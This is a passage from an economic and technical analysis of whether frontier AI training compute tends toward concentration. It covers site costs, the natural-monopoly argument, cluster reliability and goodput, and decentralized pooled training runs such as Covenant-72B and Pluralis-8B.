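A developer can lower the entry threshold by renting. Renting a 1 GW site for 100 days would cost about $2.3 billion if the owner charged only its costs, and about $6.6 billion at the revenue rate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate. Renting spreads the payments over time, but frontier developers still need a lot of money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

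Ten owners with 100 MW each could also combine their sites for one run. Their unit costs would be nearly the same as those of a 1 GW site, and low-communication methods have worked well with about ten groups. But each owner would give up about $660 million in rent over the 100 days, and would need to expect its share in the model to be worth at least that much. The members would also be large businesses. A pool of 20 MW sites, at $760 million each, would need 50 owners.

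### The case for natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several can. Korinek and Vipra argue that the market for frontier models has features that push it in this direction. Their reasoning can be put in five steps:

1. A developer's average cost falls as it gains users, because they share the fixed cost of pre-training.
2. One model can serve many industries, so a developer can spread the fixed cost across all of them.
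3. The fixed cost is rising fast, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support.
4. Leading developers have further advantages. Users tend to stay with a familiar product, their activity provides training data, and a better model helps its developer build the next one.
5. Developers that cannot cover their costs leave or merge, and the few survivors can charge monopoly prices.

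To illustrate the third step, suppose that each year customers pay $300 billion more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $50 billion to stay at the frontier. The market can support six developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier doubles and customers' payments above running costs grow by half, the market can support only four. If both double, it can still support six. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing contributed to the 2024 deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired key staff from the startups Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai.

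The number of strong rivals is evidence against the argument. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4. In head-to-head comparisons, users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's, which ranked second, only about 55% of the time. Meta, which was then outside the top four, has since trained a frontier model at its Prometheus campus.

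Models also become obsolete quickly. Each of the top four developers in November 2024 had released or updated its best model in the previous three months. A newcomer can therefore skip the older generations and spend its money on the next one, as xAI did. But every developer must also keep paying the fixed cost, so quick obsolescence strengthens the third step as well as weakening the leaders' hold.

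Price competition has a similar double effect. In the Bertrand model of competition, rivals with nearly identical products undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of serving one more customer. Korinek and Vipra found that prices for AI models in 2024 were close to this point. While this lasts, customers benefit and no developer has monopoly power. But nothing is left to pay for training, so developers depend on investors who expect higher profits later, and the fifth step follows if those investors lose patience.

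The advantages in the fourth step are weaker than those of social networks, since people gain little from others using the same chatbot. Korinek and Vipra also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that extra data can help lagging firms more than leaders if the benefits of more data shrink quickly enough. They are more worried about AI speeding up AI research. If a better model always produces an even better successor, a small lead could grow until no rival can catch up.

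A company with a monopoly in models would not necessarily own all the chips. It could rent them from a hundred owners, as OpenAI and Anthropic have rented from cloud companies. Those owners would then have only one large customer for frontier training, and that customer could push down the price it paid and would decide what to train on their chips.

### Spending and strain in 2026

The largest companies are meeting the entry threshold with sums no small owner can match. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reported in July that they were expected to spend another $745 billion that year. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend $180–190 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027. By July, Alphabet had raised the upper end for 2026 to $205 billion.

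Their commitments for later years are larger still. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg count, puts the total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $3 trillion. About $1.3 trillion is for future lease payments and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet's share exceeds $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta's exceeds $800 billion, almost half of it for data centre leases that have not started and run for up to 30 years. The totals include some unrelated spending, such as content licences and Meta's consumer devices.

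Under the leases, other companies will own many of the buildings the hyperscalers use. When even the largest companies need outside money, ownership can become more dispersed while the tenant keeps control of the computing.

Spending on this scale has used up most of the companies' spare cash. Free cash flow is the money left from operations after paying for buildings and equipment. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft still had a combined free cash flow of $209 billion in the year to September 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by these four and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Business Chief reports that Amazon's free cash flow fell to $1.2 billion, from $25.9 billion a year earlier.

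Oracle's free cash flow was the first of the five to turn negative because of AI spending, and the company expects it to be positive again by 2028. It plans to reduce its early costs through credit from suppliers and advance payments from customers. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since it went public in 2004. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in a day after it announced this and its higher spending plans.

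In a broader sell-off that autumn, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, The Next Web reported. Reuters linked the fall to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. But money was not yet the main limit on growth, at least for the leading developers. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to building more computing power.

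### Whether a downturn would disperse chips

If demand for AI fell sharply, chips would become cheaper and more people could afford them. If a buyer got a 1 GW site for 30% of its original price, with the same useful life and interest rate, its cost would fall from 81 cents to about 30 cents per H100-equivalent-hour. The frontier might also advance more slowly, giving pools of smaller owners time to catch up.

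Most chips would probably keep running. Once an owner has paid for a site, operating it costs only about 9 cents per H100-equivalent-hour, so renting at almost any price is better than switching off. Owners with large debts could still go bankrupt, and their lenders would then look for buyers at a time when few companies could raise money.

The newest equipment is hard to sell to small owners because of its power and cooling needs. ChinaTalk gives the maximum power of an eight-chip H200 server as about 10 kilowatts, which a university or a small company could supply. Analysys Mason reports that a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws up to 142 kilowatts, about as much as 120 American homes, and needs liquid cooling. A buyer would usually have to take over the existing site or rent space in another suitable one. Older servers could therefore spread to many owners while companies with cash buy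 the newest sites whole.

Korinek and Vipra's comparison with digital platforms also points towards concentration, because many platforms competed at a loss for years before a shake-out left one or a few dominant firms. But that history is about companies with users and software, not the resale of chips, and this time the richest potential buyers have made very large commitments of their own. A short downturn would probably favour companies with other profitable businesses, such as Alphabet with its advertising. In a long downturn, even those companies might have to sell sites or cancel leases, and outside investors, governments or groups of smaller operators could take over the sites.

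### Capital and premise 2

For capital, premise 2's claim that only very large operators can build and run capacity cheaply is weak. An operator with 100 MW and good credit can probably get within about 10% of a very large operator's unit cost, unless the larger one designs its own chips or gets large discounts. The entry threshold is a much stronger reason for concentration, because a record-sized site costs tens of billions of dollars and that cost has been at least doubling every year or so. Medium-sized owners could reach the threshold together, but each would need billions of dollars and a reason to train a shared model instead of renting out its capacity.

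## Operating expertise: keeping very large clusters working

A company that can pay for a large cluster and power it still has to keep the chips working together. In ordinary training, one broken chip stops the whole job, so bigger clusters stop more often. Premise 2 would be stronger if only the largest operators knew how to handle these interruptions.

### Why failures grow with size

Suppose each chip runs for an average of m hours before it fails, and chips fail independently of one another. A cluster of N chips then has N times as many failures as a single chip, so:

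time between failures of the cluster = m ÷ N

Google saw the same proportional decline when it trained its first Gemini models, according to *Gemini* (2023). Meta's log in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) can be used to estimate m. Training on about 16,000 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days, and 419 of those interruptions were unexpected. An unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours implies that m is about 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 1,000 chips would fail about every 50 hours, and one of 200,000 chips about every 15 minutes.

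Network links fail too. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between a chip and its switch lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 chips would hit its first failure in under half an hour.

Failure rates vary widely between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a figure from Meta of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips, about a sixth of what the Llama 3 rate implies. Failures are also not always independent. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several power faults that each disabled the startup's entire cluster.

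### From failures to lost time

Operators limit the work lost to failures by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the state of the run. If a cluster saves one every 30 minutes, a failure destroys 15 minutes of work on average. If restarting takes 10 minutes, each failure sets the run back 25 minutes. With 16,000 chips and a failure every 3.1 hours, the cluster loses about 13% of its time. With 200,000 chips and a failure every 15 minutes, the run would hardly advance, because the next failure would usually come before the cluster had redone the lost work.

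Meta's paper *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* estimates one failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of about 98,000 chips. Each restart took 10 minutes, which left 44% of the time for training. Restarts also get slower as clusters grow. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

Meta's solution restarts only the copy of the model that contains the failed chip, much as Decoupled DiLoCo does. When that copy is ready, it fetches the current parameters from a healthy copy and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, after which all the copies match again. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised productive time to 80%.

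The table compares published goodput figures. The ByteDance figure comes second-hand from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives the figure for LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The report calls this figure "availability", and the figure may not subtract work the cluster had to repeat.

| Operator and run | Chips | Productive time |
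|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,000 | Over 90% |
| Meta, later training job | About 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, test of partial restarts | About 98,000 | 80% |
| ByteDance, three months | 9,600 | 97% |
| Meituan, LongCat-Flash | Tens of thousands | 98.5% |
| Reflection AI, Beam | 6,144 | 77% overall, 92% in the last 3.4 days |

Engineers measure how fast a cluster trains by its utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into the model's arithmetic. Goodput does not measure this speed.

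### What the operators have to know

A chip that slows down is harder to find than one that stops outright, because it often produces no error message, but it still delays all the others. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 chips, in which 59% of large jobs had such slow parts and finished 35% later on average.

Chips that silently give wrong answers are worse. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, engineers traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly became enormous, and the engineers found the faulty server by working out which one held them. Meta also built a test that repeats the same training steps on a server, and any difference in the results reveals a fault. Meituan's software repeats one sensitive calculation during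 the training run, at moments when the chips would otherwise be idle.

Saving progress takes skill because a checkpoint, the saved state of a training run, can be huge. One for Beam took up 7.7 terabytes. Reflection AI's engineers wrote a separate program that stores the checkpoint while the chips keep training and can finish saving it even if training crashes. Interruptions also slow training after it resumes. The median Beam restart took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step, and the cluster then needed 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed.

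The scheduler assigns chips to jobs. It has to keep the chips that share a copy of the model close together and quickly replace any that fail. Reflection AI used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the main job. The other eight did less urgent work until the main job needed them as spares.

Operators also have to tune parallelism, because a way of dividing the model that works well on a small cluster can work poorly on a larger one. When the developers of Solar Open, a Korean model with 102 billion parameters, went from 16 servers to 60, training speed fell from 5,500 tokens per second to 4,267 (presumably per chip), and they had to divide the model differently to recover the lost speed.

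Training can also become unstable. Unusual data, a flaw in the model's design or a faulty chip can make the loss jump suddenly, and engineers then have to decide whether to go back to an earlier checkpoint or change the method. The startup Arcee trained Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, on 17 trillion tokens without such a jump. AI Council's *Trinity*, a summary of a talk about Trinity Large, mentions a new way of balancing work among the model's expert subnetworks and a method of mixing documents that makes batches more alike.

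### What a small team can buy

Much of the software is free. TorchTitan, a training framework from the PyTorch project, divides a model among chips. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* reports that engineers used it with other open software on 256 chips at the neocloud Nebius, and raised the training speed of a model the size of DeepSeek v3 from 651 to 918 tokens per second.

Small teams can also pay others to run the machines. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips in a cluster that Prime Intellect managed, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes software that detects a failed server and automatically requests a replacement from IBM's cloud. AI Engineer's *The infrastructure behind Krea 2* (2026) reports that Krea, a startup that makes image models, removes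 any chip hotter than about 78 degrees and has its provider replace it. Krea also switched to paid storage after a free system broke.

Buying these services reduces the economy of scale in staffing. Suppose a team of 50 engineers costs $25 million a year. The team adds 29 cents to each chip-hour if its cost is spread over 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than a third of the 81 cents a chip-hour itself costs at a large site. It adds about 2 cents at a 100 MW site with 120,000 H100-equivalents, and 0.3 cents across a million. A provider can share one team among many customers, so a small developer does not have to pay for all 50 engineers.

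Some faults appear only in large jobs. On the Solar Open cluster, a storage bottleneck slowed a job on 60 servers but had not shown up in tests on two to four. Lablup and four other companies found the cause by sharing their monitoring data. Nous Research's *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* points out that published papers rarely describe such debugging. Even routine updates can cause trouble on new hardware. In *Trinity Large & torchtitan*, Sirovatka (2026) recalls that a software upgrade cut Trinity Large's training speed by 10%.

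A rich operator can discover some of these problems in advance. Meta simulated a 100,000-chip job on CPUs and found that the copies of the model took 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. Its engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready. But the simulation cannot reveal faults in the AI chips or in the code that runs on them.

### Large owners without the skill, and small ones with it

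Owning many chips does not guarantee using them well. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia chips but only about 11% utilisation, while most of its rivals found it hard to exceed 40%. At 40%, about 140,000 of the same chips would have done as much work. Poor skill may not be the only reason for the low utilisation, since chips also sit idle between experiments. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design* reports that a Korean investment bank instead blamed mixing three generations of chips in one cluster.

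Reflection AI, with far fewer chips, shows how quickly a smaller company can learn. Its pre-training run for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, lasted 21.9 days. The company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, and in the rest it recovered from 103 failures, or one every 4.7 hours. Near the end, engineers relaunched the run with better fault detection, new alert settings and a different checkpoint schedule, and goodput rose from 73% to 92%.

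Inexperience was expensive until then, because each productive hour at 77% goodput costs 26% more than at ByteDance's 97%. At 92%, it costs only about 5% more. Beam's utilisation was also modest, at 21% during steady training. Krea did worse on reliability, and its large runs crashed in less than eight hours.

### Domyn's trillion-parameter model on a public supercomputer

The Italian company Domyn is trying to train a very large model without a cluster of its own. It leads EUROPA, a consortium with two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. The European Commission announced in June that the group would build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The consortium works on JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, which hundreds of research projects share.

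Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, reports experiments with a model that has 952 billion parameters and uses 32.8 billion of them for each token. One copy of the model occupied 384 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each of which combines an AI processor (GPU) with a general-purpose one (CPU). The link between the GPU and CPU carries 900 gigabytes per second, but the connections between servers carry only about 25 gigabytes per second per chip. Memory was also tight because each CPU in the JUPITER supercomputer has 120 gigabytes, although the chip's design allows up to 480.

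At first, each chip processed only 90 tokens per second. Three of the changes that followed were:

- **Less traffic from the optimiser.** The consortium used Muon, an optimiser that works on whole matrices. If the pieces of a matrix are on different chips, the chips have to collect them first. Storing the matrices differently removed most of this traffic.
- **Using the ordinary processor's memory.** Chips normally keep intermediate results until they calculate the corrections. The engineers moved some of these results to the ordinary processor over the fast link.
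- **Reordering the work.** A change in how chips prepare to collect parameters freed about 14 gigabytes on each one.

These and other changes raised speed to about 1,300 tokens per second per chip, 14 times the starting speed. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about a quarter of the chip's theoretical speed. Beam's figure was 21% on newer chips, so this seems a respectable result for such a model.

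The experiments show that a small team can tune a very large model on unsuitable hardware, but not that it can keep a run going for months. At this speed, one copy would process 43 billion tokens a day and take about 460 days to get through 20 trillion. Five copies on 1,920 chips could finish in about three months if no time were lost to failures or synchronisation. Even then, the run would use about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

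Alps, a public supercomputer in Switzerland, provides better evidence of sustained operation. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers kept training jobs for the Apertus models stable for weeks to months on up to 4,096 chips. They changed the scheduler to allow longer jobs and to warn a job before stopping it, so it could save its progress.

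### Do AI agents lower the barrier?

AI agents can already do some of this work. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, reports that trial agents cut the average time to diagnose a fault from tens of minutes to a few minutes. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) surveys systems in which agents tune training jobs by working out whether arithmetic, memory or communication is slowing a job, then proposing a new way to divide the model. PyTorch's *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* (2026) describes memory settings, added in June 2026, that are designed for agents to adjust. Anyone can use these settings, which helps small teams most because they have the fewest specialists.

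According to the survey, researchers have tested agents' ability to diagnose real incidents in AI clusters, but not their ability to fix the faults. Simpler automation has already produced much of the gain in recovery speed. In *SIGMA* (2025), fixed rules helped cut the average recovery time from 2.52 hours to less than 10 minutes on a cluster of new hardware. Reflection AI's automatic system resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures during reinforcement learning. In clusters like these, agents would probably save more engineer time than chip time.

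Some evidence also suggests that agents benefit large operators more than small ones. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (2026) reports a ten-week trial on millions of optical links in working data centres, where agents reduced faults by over 60%. The agents used a language model adapted to the field and a memory of earlier cases, and an operator with a few thousand chips has far fewer cases to learn from. The largest laboratories could extend their advantage by keeping their strongest agents private, but outsiders cannot tell how much better those agents are at this work. For clusters of a few thousand chips, the published evidence suggests that agents reduce the expertise operators need, mainly by helping with tuning and diagnosis.

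### How far expertise supports premise 2

Operating expertise gives little support to premise 2 for clusters of up to several thousand chips. Arcee and Reflection AI completed large runs at that size, and a company can hire help or learn from its mistakes within weeks. The premise is stronger at 100,000 chips and above. The detailed public evidence at that scale comes from Meta, which still lost a fifth of the time with its improved method.

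Dividing a run among several owners could reduce the skill each one needs. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a group of 10,000 chips would fail about every five hours. With partial restarts or low-communication training, the other groups could carry on. If ten owners each ran a group of that size, each would face a problem that mid-sized companies have already handled. A network of volunteers' machines would be much harder to run because they may disconnect at any moment.

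## How much computing power independent owners have pooled

Networks of independent owners have trained language models even though volunteers' machines disconnect without warning. Premise 3, that small owners cannot pool enough computing power to match the largest operators, therefore depends on how many chips these networks can attract and keep.

### The main pooled runs

The table covers pre-training runs, with total FLOP calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The details of INTELLECT-1 come from *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, and Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists the company's other runs. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the model of the same name and for Nous Research's Consilience.

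| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 30 contributors, up to 14 servers at once |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only |
| Node0-7.5B (September 2025) | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer-grade chips |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, up to 20 at once |
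| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributors' machines |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | – |

A training run can have many participants and still be small. Node0-7.5B, which Pluralis says involved 1,700 chips, used about one three-hundredth as much computation as Covenant-72B. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so most hobbyists could not have joined.

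The time lost to synchronisation has fallen. In the INTELLECT-1 run, servers synchronised after every 38 minutes of training. This took a median of 103 seconds between American servers (4% of the chips' time) and 469 seconds when servers in Europe and Asia also took part (17%). Covenant-72B is seven times larger, but synchronising took only 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training (5.5%), because the software compressed each update more than 146-fold. Pluralis-8B ran on slower and more varied machines and processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralised cluster would have.

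Pluralis-8B was also a small network. It processed about 170,000 tokens per second, at 4.2 tokens per second for every trillion FLOP per second of pooled speed. The whole network therefore had a pooled speed of about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the theoretical speed of about 41 H100 chips. A snapshot of Pluralis's dashboard during the run shows that the company supplied 92% of the computing power and outside contributors supplied 8%, the equivalent of two or three H100s.

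### Results against centrally trained models

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on three pooled models and three conventional ones. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and guessing gives a score of about 25. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

| Model | Training | Total FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
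|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Pooled | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Central | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Consilience | Pooled | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Pooled | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | Central | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Central | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

INTELLECT-1 did worse than a Meta model that took 40% more computing to train, by margins ranging from slight to clear. Its developers also compared it with Meta's first LLaMA models, which were trained on the same number of tokens. In the developers' version of the MMLU test, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5, between the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA (35.1) and the 13-billion-parameter one (46.9). On HellaSwag, it scored below both.

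Consilience did far worse than expected for its size. Its training used more than three times as much computing as LLaMA-2-7B's, yet it scored lower on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, and its MMLU result was no better than guessing. They tested a version from a run they describe as still in progress, so a finished model might have scored higher. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run as proof that training over the internet works at this size, and announces a move to smaller experiments and further training of existing models. The company's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes one result, a run on 24 machines that processed 144,000 tokens per second. The machines communicated while training continued, so communication added no delay.

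Covenant-72B is the first pooled model to match conventional ones of its size. It used 13% less computing than K2, beating it on three of the seven tests and losing on four. Lidin and colleagues attribute most of the differences to data and training recipes rather than to the network, so the scores don't show exactly how much pooling hurt performance. The comparison with LLaMA-2-70B probably favors Covenant-72B, because public training data had improved since Meta built its model in 2023. Jack Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

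No larger pooled run seems to have finished in the second half of 2026. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that the network behind Covenant-72B planned to train a model 14 times as large in May, but nobody appears to have published the result. The largest open project of the autumn depended on a single donor. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model with 23 billion active parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens using computing power from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Training it takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

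### Growth rates and the catch-up calculation

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest pooled runs used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest central ones. But the pooled runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. If both rates continued, pooled training would gain on the frontier by a factor of four each year:

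years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5) = log(1,000) ÷ log(4) ≈ 5

Epoch AI's own answer is five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000.

Pooled training fell short of its trend of twentyfold annual growth in the first year after Epoch AI measured the gap between pooled and central training. Twenty times the computing used for Consilience would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that. If central training kept growing fivefold a year, the gap has roughly tripled since the measurement. One year is weak evidence, since a single large run could put pooled training back on its trend.

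Over the longer term, 20-fold annual growth would be hard to sustain, because five years of it would mean a 3.2-million-fold increase. The early projects were so small that adding a few dozen servers could produce a huge percentage increase. Repeating that growth would require far more chips than any volunteer network has gathered. Epoch AI used two other kinds of network to judge how large pooled training might become.

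Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move on volunteers' computers, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that speed, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 and about a twenty-fifth of the amount used for Grok 4. Folding@home's machines worked on separate pieces of a problem and did not need to synchronise, so a training network with the same chips would do less useful work.

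The other comparison is Bitcoin, whose miners compete for payments by making trillions of guesses at a numerical puzzle. Epoch AI values their equipment at about $30 billion, by multiplying the network's speed by a mining company's cost per unit of speed. The same money would buy a little less than a gigawatt of AI data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised chips cannot train a model, so the comparison only measures how much money dispersed owners have been willing to invest.

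Jaghouar and colleagues also point out that the Bitcoin network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years. But the network looks larger when measured by electricity use than by cost. Ten gigawatts of AI data centres would cost about $380 billion at the price of a typical American site, more than ten times the value of the mining equipment.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that pooled runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their current growth rate could last three to six years. At 20-fold a year, though, they would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. The three-to-six-year estimate fits the fourfold annual rate at which pooled training gains on the frontier, which assumes that the frontier also keeps growing. Even 5,000-fold growth is far below the 3.2 million-fold needed to catch up. Pooled runs would need much less growth if the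 frontier slowed, and only 1,000-fold if the largest central runs stopped growing.

The Covenant network may be smaller than Epoch AI's comparison implies. Epoch AI put its speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 1/300 that of Microsoft's Atlanta site. According to Lidin and colleagues, each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step and took 30 steps per round. At that rate, 20 participants would process 236 million tokens every 21 minutes, or about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which would make Atlanta nearly 4,000 times as fast.

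### Why owners join and stay

Covenant-72B's participants earned TAO, the digital currency of a blockchain network called Bittensor. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain, so the network can pay people who stay anonymous. Participants can sell TAO at its market price to pay for electricity and chips.

A network that pays in its own currency can buy computing without raising money first, but its budget then depends on what buyers think the currency is worth. On 10 April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor after a dispute over who controlled Bittensor. BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain services, reports that Covenant AI's founder sold about $10 million of TAO, Bittensor's currency, and the price fell by 20–28%. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* puts the fall at about 15%. The fall reduced the value of everyone's TAO earnings by the same percentage. Participants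 restarted the training networks from Covenant AI's published code.

Spare capacity is cheaper to attract, because the owner of an otherwise idle chip has only to pay for electricity and go to some trouble. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* presents the freedom to leave as an advantage, since owners lose little by joining if they can quit when something better comes along. That freedom also makes the network's supply of chips least certain when chips are most valuable.

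Some owners contribute because they want such models to exist. INTELLECT-1's contributors donated their computing power, and the acknowledgements list companies such as Hugging Face and individuals known only by online nicknames. Pluralis wants the people who train a model to own it together, and its design could also give them a financial reason to stay. Each machine holds only some of the layers, so nobody can leave with the complete model, and the network could in principle charge people to use the model and share the income.

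### How a network checks strangers' work

A network that pays strangers has to expect some of them to send random numbers, copy their neighbours or skip the training. Repeating all their work would catch them but would double the cost. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience avoided most of the problem by admitting only approved participants. Covenant-72B was open to anyone with the right hardware and used a system called Gauntlet, which works like this in each round:

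1. Every participant trains on an assigned part of the data and uploads a compressed update to online storage.
2. A program called the validator quickly checks that each participant is active and has the current version of the model.
3. For a sample of participants, the validator applies the update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a small batch of data.
4. It compares the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. An honest update should help most with the assigned data, so a participant whose update does better on the other data gets a negative score.
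5. The validator combines these results with a ranking from earlier rounds and selects up to 20 updates. The software rescales them so that no single one can dominate the average.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them. The surplus gave the network replacements when someone dropped out, but the owners whose updates went unused had still used electricity to produce them. The tests are statistical, so they can show that an update improves the model's predictions on a sample of text, but they would probably miss a hidden flaw that the same update adds.

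Pluralis relies more on controlling who takes part and what each machine can do. A central program checks newcomers' software and assigns them to the layers that need more machines. A new machine then receives updates for 400 steps without contributing and processes real data for another 100 before its work counts. Only Pluralis's own machines calculate the averages, because a volunteer who left partway through would spoil part of the result. With these precautions, the model ended up close to a centrally trained reference despite 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. In smaller tests, quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging.

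### What happens when rental prices rise

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate revenue for a full 100 MW site that works out to about $2.30 per H100-equivalent-hour. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a server with eight B200s could earn roughly $1,000 a day at that rate. Suppose a network pays the server's owner $1,100 a day in tokens. The owner would do better by leaving if rents rose by 20%, or if the token lost 20% of its value while rents stayed the same.

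The network can respond by issuing more tokens, but this tends to lower their price unless demand for them also grows. Spare capacity also shrinks, because owners can find paying customers for hours that used to go unsold. Some contributors rent their chips, so higher rents directly raise their expenses. Pluralis says its runs include machines from the major cloud providers and from online marketplaces.

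Owners of old or home machines have fewer alternatives and are more likely to stay, so a network in a tight market would keep its slowest chips and lose its best ones. Low participation can also lengthen a run. Around the middle of Covenant-72B's training, too few participants were available to reach the planned number of tokens in time, so the team extended the schedule by 13,500 steps. Lidin and colleagues do not attribute the shortage to rental prices, but a price rise would have the same effect.

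These runs are also small in terms of what their chips would cost to rent. Covenant-72B needed about 81 days of training at its average participation. Renting the same chips for that long at $2.30 per H100-equivalent-hour would have cost about $1.4 million, which many companies could pay without relying on a blockchain or volunteers.

### Why running for longer does not close the gap

A network with few chips could try to compensate by training for longer, but a developer that starts later can get more from each dollar because algorithms and hardware keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three, and better hardware provides 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Together, these gains make a given budget about four times as effective each year.

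Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date and chooses only when to start. Starting earlier gives a longer run of L years but locks in older methods and chips. If r is the rate of progress, the value of the run by the deadline is proportional to:

L × e^(−rL)

This is largest when L = 1/r. With r = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's range is 6 to 14 months.

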